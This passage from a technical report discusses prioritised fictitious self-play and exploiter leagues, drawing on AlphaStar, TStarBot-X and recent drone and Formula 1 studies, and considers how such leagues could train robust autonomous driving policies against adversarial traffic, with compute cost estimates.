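Uniform sampling from a pool spends many episodes on opponents that the learner already beats almost every time. AlphaStar's league uses *prioritised fictitious self-play* (PFSP), which chooses opponents by results. If $x_B$ is the learner's probability of beating checkpoint $B$, the program draws $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The default weighting is $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly so when $p$ is large. The alternative, $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. Take three opponents that the learner beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time:

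| Weighting | Beaten 90% | Beaten 50% | Beaten 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p=1$ | 6.7% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p=2$ | 0.9% | 23.4% | 75.7% |
| $f_{\text{var}}$ | 20.9% | 58.1% | 20.9% |

Main exploiters and struggling main agents use $f_{\text{var}}$, so that they do not lose nearly every game.

Vinyals and colleagues describe $f_{\text{hard}}$ as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst case. A short calculation shows why. A small policy update against the weighted opponents follows the direction

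$$\sum_i (1-x_i)^p\,\nabla x_i,$$

which is the direction that most quickly reduces $\sum_i (1-x_i)^{p+1}$. With $p = 0$, training reduces the total failure rate. With a large $p$, it mostly reduces the highest failure rate.

In the merging game with waiting, small updates of this kind under prioritised sampling lead the driving policy to wait, for $p = 1$ or $p = 2$, provided the program keeps the success rates up to date within each training phase. If the policy instead trains to a full best response before the program updates the rates, it cycles again. With $p = 2$, a policy that merges ahead faces the closed front gap in 98% of its episodes, so it learns to merge behind. It then faces the closed rear gap in 90% of its episodes and learns to merge ahead again.

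The weighting also drops an opponent from training once the learner seems to beat it every time, since $f_{\text{hard}}(1) = 0$, so the program has to keep testing the learner against that opponent. AlphaStar's league does this by playing separate evaluation games throughout training. The risk of dropping an opponent too early is greater in driving, where success rates are often close to 100%. A driving policy that fails against an adversary 1% of the time has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 100 episodes.

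### Ablations of sampling and exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's components separately in smaller experiments, using one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. To test opponent sampling, they trained main agents without exploiters. The table gives each method's Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents. As a measure of forgetting, it also gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

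| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions, uniform | 1,143 | 69% |
| All past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained against the latest opponent became strong but lost old skills. Training only against past versions preserved those skills but made agents much weaker. Mixing the two produced strong agents that kept their old skills. Prioritised sampling raised the rating by 130 points compared with uniform sampling but hardly affected forgetting, so nearly all the protection against forgetting came from having past versions in the pool.

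Another experiment added the exploiters one type at a time, starting from the half-and-half mixture:

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column compares whole leagues by playing their equilibrium mixtures against each other, so a league scores badly if a rival league can exploit it. Both types of exploiter improved both measures. However, the test agents used for the Elo ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, which may favour the league that trained with similar opponents. If the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each agent separately, the leagues with exploiters also used more computing power.

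The full run gives some direct evidence that the exploiters kept cycling while the main agents mostly progressed. Vinyals and colleagues searched the cross-play results for loops of three checkpoints in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3,000,000 loops that included an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters make up three quarters of the learners, so main agents would have fewer loops by chance. But if each learner had saved equally many checkpoints, chance alone would predict about 47,000 loops among main agents.

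Two other results support this. The main agents steadily improved against 17 held-out strategies, and the equilibrium mixture of all checkpoints put most of its weight on recent ones. AlphaStar's rank among humans is weaker evidence of robustness, because its opponents did not know whom they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

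### Exploiters that all find the same attack

Exploiters do not guarantee varied attacks. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league in *TStarBot-X* with far less computing power, generating game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early rushes, and the whole league used only a few types of unit.

Han and colleagues then started some exploiters from different networks, each fine-tuned on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy. Other new exploiters continued training from old ones. These changes produced a much wider range of strategies. Together with two changes to how the agents learned, they led to a final agent that beat two Grandmaster-level humans 7–0 and 4–1. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained to pursue specific goals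 are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

In a driving league, engineers could similarly fine-tune separate copies of an ordinary traffic model on recorded cut-ins, hard braking and late merges, then start one exploiter from each copy.

### A league for driving

The driving policy takes the place of the main agent, and the exploiters control other vehicles. A round could run as follows:

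1. Train the driving policy with, say, 20% of episodes in ordinary traffic, 30% against the current exploiters and 50% against saved adversaries, chosen by prioritised sampling. Save a checkpoint.
2. Freeze the driving policy and train a main exploiter against it, starting from the model of ordinary traffic. When the exploiter causes failures often enough, or its budget runs out, save it to the pool and reset it.
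3. Train a league exploiter against all the saved driving policies, and reset it only occasionally.
4. Return to step 1.

Ordinary traffic needs its own share of training because prioritised sampling would otherwise rarely select it. With $p = 2$, traffic that the policy handles 99% of the time gets 1/2,500 of the weight of an attack that it survives half the time. The policy could then forget how to drive normally, as the wind-farm controllers forgot how to work with accurate sensors.

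Each new main exploiter also tests how exploitable the driving policy is, because it trains against a frozen copy that has not trained against it. If successive exploiters with the same training budget cause fewer failures, the policy is probably becoming more robust, since a policy that merely cycled would keep losing to new exploiters. AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful over time.

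The league exploiter looks for attacks that work against every saved driving policy. Such an attack may reveal a shared weakness, such as a missing input, or it may cause a crash that no driver could avoid.

### Unavoidable crashes, unclear wins and unequal roles

Prioritised sampling favours unavoidable crashes. Suppose a driving policy survives one attack 90% of the time, another 50% and a third never, because the other car rams it from too close to escape. With $p = 2$, the third attack is used in 79% of episodes, though the policy can learn nothing from it. This problem has no close equivalent in StarCraft, where both sides begin with similar resources and either can win.

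Using $f_{\text{var}}$ removes the third attack, but it would also remove an attack that a better driver could survive, because the success rate is zero in both cases. Engineers could limit the pool to attacks that some driving policy has survived, as Mei and colleagues do for their traffic scenes. They could also search for an escape route with a planner that knows the attacker's path in advance, and exclude the attack from training if the planner finds none.

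Driving also lacks a clear equivalent of a win. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020), a rule-based driver mostly got stuck behind the adversarial vehicles, while a learned driver mostly crashed. If every episode without a crash counted as a win, the rule-based driver would look nearly unbeatable, and prioritised sampling would stop presenting the attacks that block it. A better score might be 0 for a crash and otherwise the share of the route completed within a time limit.

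AlphaStar's 70% threshold for saving an exploiter may be far too high for driving. An adversary restricted to realistic manoeuvres might cause a good driver to crash in only 5% of episodes, which is still a serious weakness. Engineers could save an exploiter when it causes clearly more crashes than ordinary traffic. But prioritised sampling exaggerates small differences when failure rates are this low. At $p = 2$, an adversary that causes failures in 5% of episodes appears 25 times as often as one that causes them in 1%.

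Drivers and adversaries also have different roles, whereas AlphaStar's agents all play the same game, so any checkpoint can serve as an opponent for any learner. A driving policy cannot take the adversary's place, so a driving league needs a separate pool for each side, and its main agents play against current adversaries instead of one another. This may make the league simpler, because engineers deploy only the driving policy, and an adversary with one effective trick is useful even if a slightly different driver would easily defeat it.

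### The nearest evidence: races and drone interception

A short literature search found no study that trains a driving policy against a league of adversarial traffic. The lane-change study just mentioned trained 100 adversaries against each of two fixed drivers, much as a league would train main exploiters, but used them only for evaluation. Wei and colleagues use plain alternation in their CARRL method, reasoning that constantly changing attacks prevent overfitting to fixed patterns. In AlphaStar's ablations, the agents that trained against the latest opponent forgot the most, which suggests that this reasoning is only partly true.

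In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained racing drones with a simplified league. A learner's opponents came from its own history of about 55 checkpoints with probability 75%, and otherwise from 20 fixed policies. The newest checkpoint in the history appeared about 37 times as often as the oldest. Four of the fixed policies had learned to fly fast laps alone and ignored other drones, and the other 16 were checkpoints from four drones that had learned together. The league had no exploiters and did not use success rates to choose opponents.

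Geles and colleagues compared the training methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races. Drones trained only against their own history completed about 80% of the race on average, with a lap time of 5.06 seconds. The league's drones completed more of the race, with a faster lap time of 4.96 seconds. The fixed policies seem to have helped, though some test opponents were trained by the same methods as those policies, which favours the league. When four copies of one policy raced each other, drones from both methods completed about 90% of the race, and the league's advantage appeared only in larger groups.

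Drones that learned together avoided one another almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, completion fell to about 60% because they had adapted to particular partners. For driving, the most useful part of this design may be the four policies that ignored the other drones. Reckless drivers that ignore nearby cars take little compute to train and need no adversarial reward.

*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026) covers race strategy, not vehicle control. Each agent decides once per lap how much fuel and battery energy to use and whether to change tyres. In each race, the learner's opponent is drawn uniformly at random from the agents with the highest Elo ratings. A new agent joins this pool once its rating exceeds the best by 10 points. The strongest agent ended with a rating of 1,970 and beat the next three,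 whose ratings were between 914 and 970.

The experiment does not compare this sampling rule with any other, so it can't show whether the rule helped. Keeping only the top-ranked opponents could also cause forgetting, because a low-rated agent may still have one tactic that beats the learner.

Fieni and colleagues also found that rewarding only the win made training unstable and led the agents to concentrate on interfering with each other. They added a reward each lap for being ahead and call the resulting game non-zero-sum. But if both cars receive this reward, one car gains from the gap what the other loses, and one of them gets the winner's bonus. Apart from ties, the two cars' rewards add up to a constant, so the game is still zero-sum in effect. The improvement therefore more likely came from the more frequent feedback than from any change in what the cars compete for.

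*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) is the study closest in structure to alternating training. In its simulation, three drones with nets chase one evader. Each side has its own pool of checkpoints. One side trains until it does well enough against the other side's whole pool, then saves a checkpoint and stays frozen while the other side trains. Half of the episodes use the latest opponent, and half use prioritised sampling with $f(x) = (1-x)^2$.

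Drones can crash, so Gavin and Bronz replaced the win rate with a score. If the pursuers catch the evader after $t$ out of $\tau$ steps, they score $1 - t/\tau$. They score 0 if they crash or run out of time, and 1 if the evader crashes. The evader's score is 1 minus the pursuers' score. An evader that often crashes by itself therefore gets little weight as a training opponent.

The table shows how often the pursuers caught the evader without a crash, over 10,000 episodes per pairing:

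| Pursuers' training opponents | Scripted evader | Evader trained against latest pursuers | Evader trained with prioritised sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Latest evader | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Latest and prioritised | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

Prioritised sampling gave much better pursuers in every column, and it also produced the evader that was hardest for the other pursuers to catch. Some of the gain may come from learning to fly better against varied, difficult opponents, and not only from remembering old ones. Pursuers that trained exclusively against the scripted evader had nothing to forget, yet they caught it less often than the pursuers with prioritised sampling did. The study has no version with uniform sampling, so the benefit could come from the pool itself and not from the priorities.

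In all three studies, opponents have different goals from adversarial traffic. Racing rivals try to win, not to cause a crash. Geles and colleagues penalise drones for collisions and for flying too close, and the Formula 1 model has no collisions at all. In the interception study, contact reduces both sides' reward, and neither side gains reward when the other crashes. These results support training against varied opponents, but they cannot show how a driving policy would cope with exploiters whose only aim is to make it fail.

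### Computing costs

AlphaStar's league used 384 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, while the vehicle studies needed a single machine:

| System | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 384 TPUs | 44 days |
| TStarBot-X | 144 GPUs | 57 days |
| Drone racing | 1 GPU | 27 hours, plus training the fixed opponents |
| Drone interception | 1 GPU | 5.5 hours |
| Formula 1 strategy | 1 workstation | 3 hours |

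Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A StarCraft game has thousands of steps and a huge number of possible actions, whereas a Formula 1 race in the strategy model has one decision per lap. The three vehicle studies also trained no exploiters alongside the main learner.

Plain alternation trains two learners, while a driving league with one driving policy, one main exploiter and two league exploiters trains four. If each learner gets 1,000 episodes per round, 100 rounds take 200,000 episodes under plain alternation and 400,000 in the league. The league may need even more episodes in practice because exploiters start again after a reset. If an attack takes 10,000 episodes to learn, a main exploiter with 1,000 per round learns only ten attacks in 100 rounds.

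Keeping success rates up to date requires additional episodes. Testing the current driving policy against 50 saved adversaries, with 100 episodes each, takes 5,000 episodes, as many as the policy trains on in five rounds. Results from training episodes can replace part of this testing, as long as every adversary appears in a small minimum share of those episodes.

Engineers can get some of the benefits of a league without building all of it. They can add prioritised sampling to an existing opponent pool without any extra learners, which is essentially what Gavin and Bronz did. A single main exploiter that resets regularly would be a sensible next addition, since it both adds new attacks to the pool and tests the driving policy.
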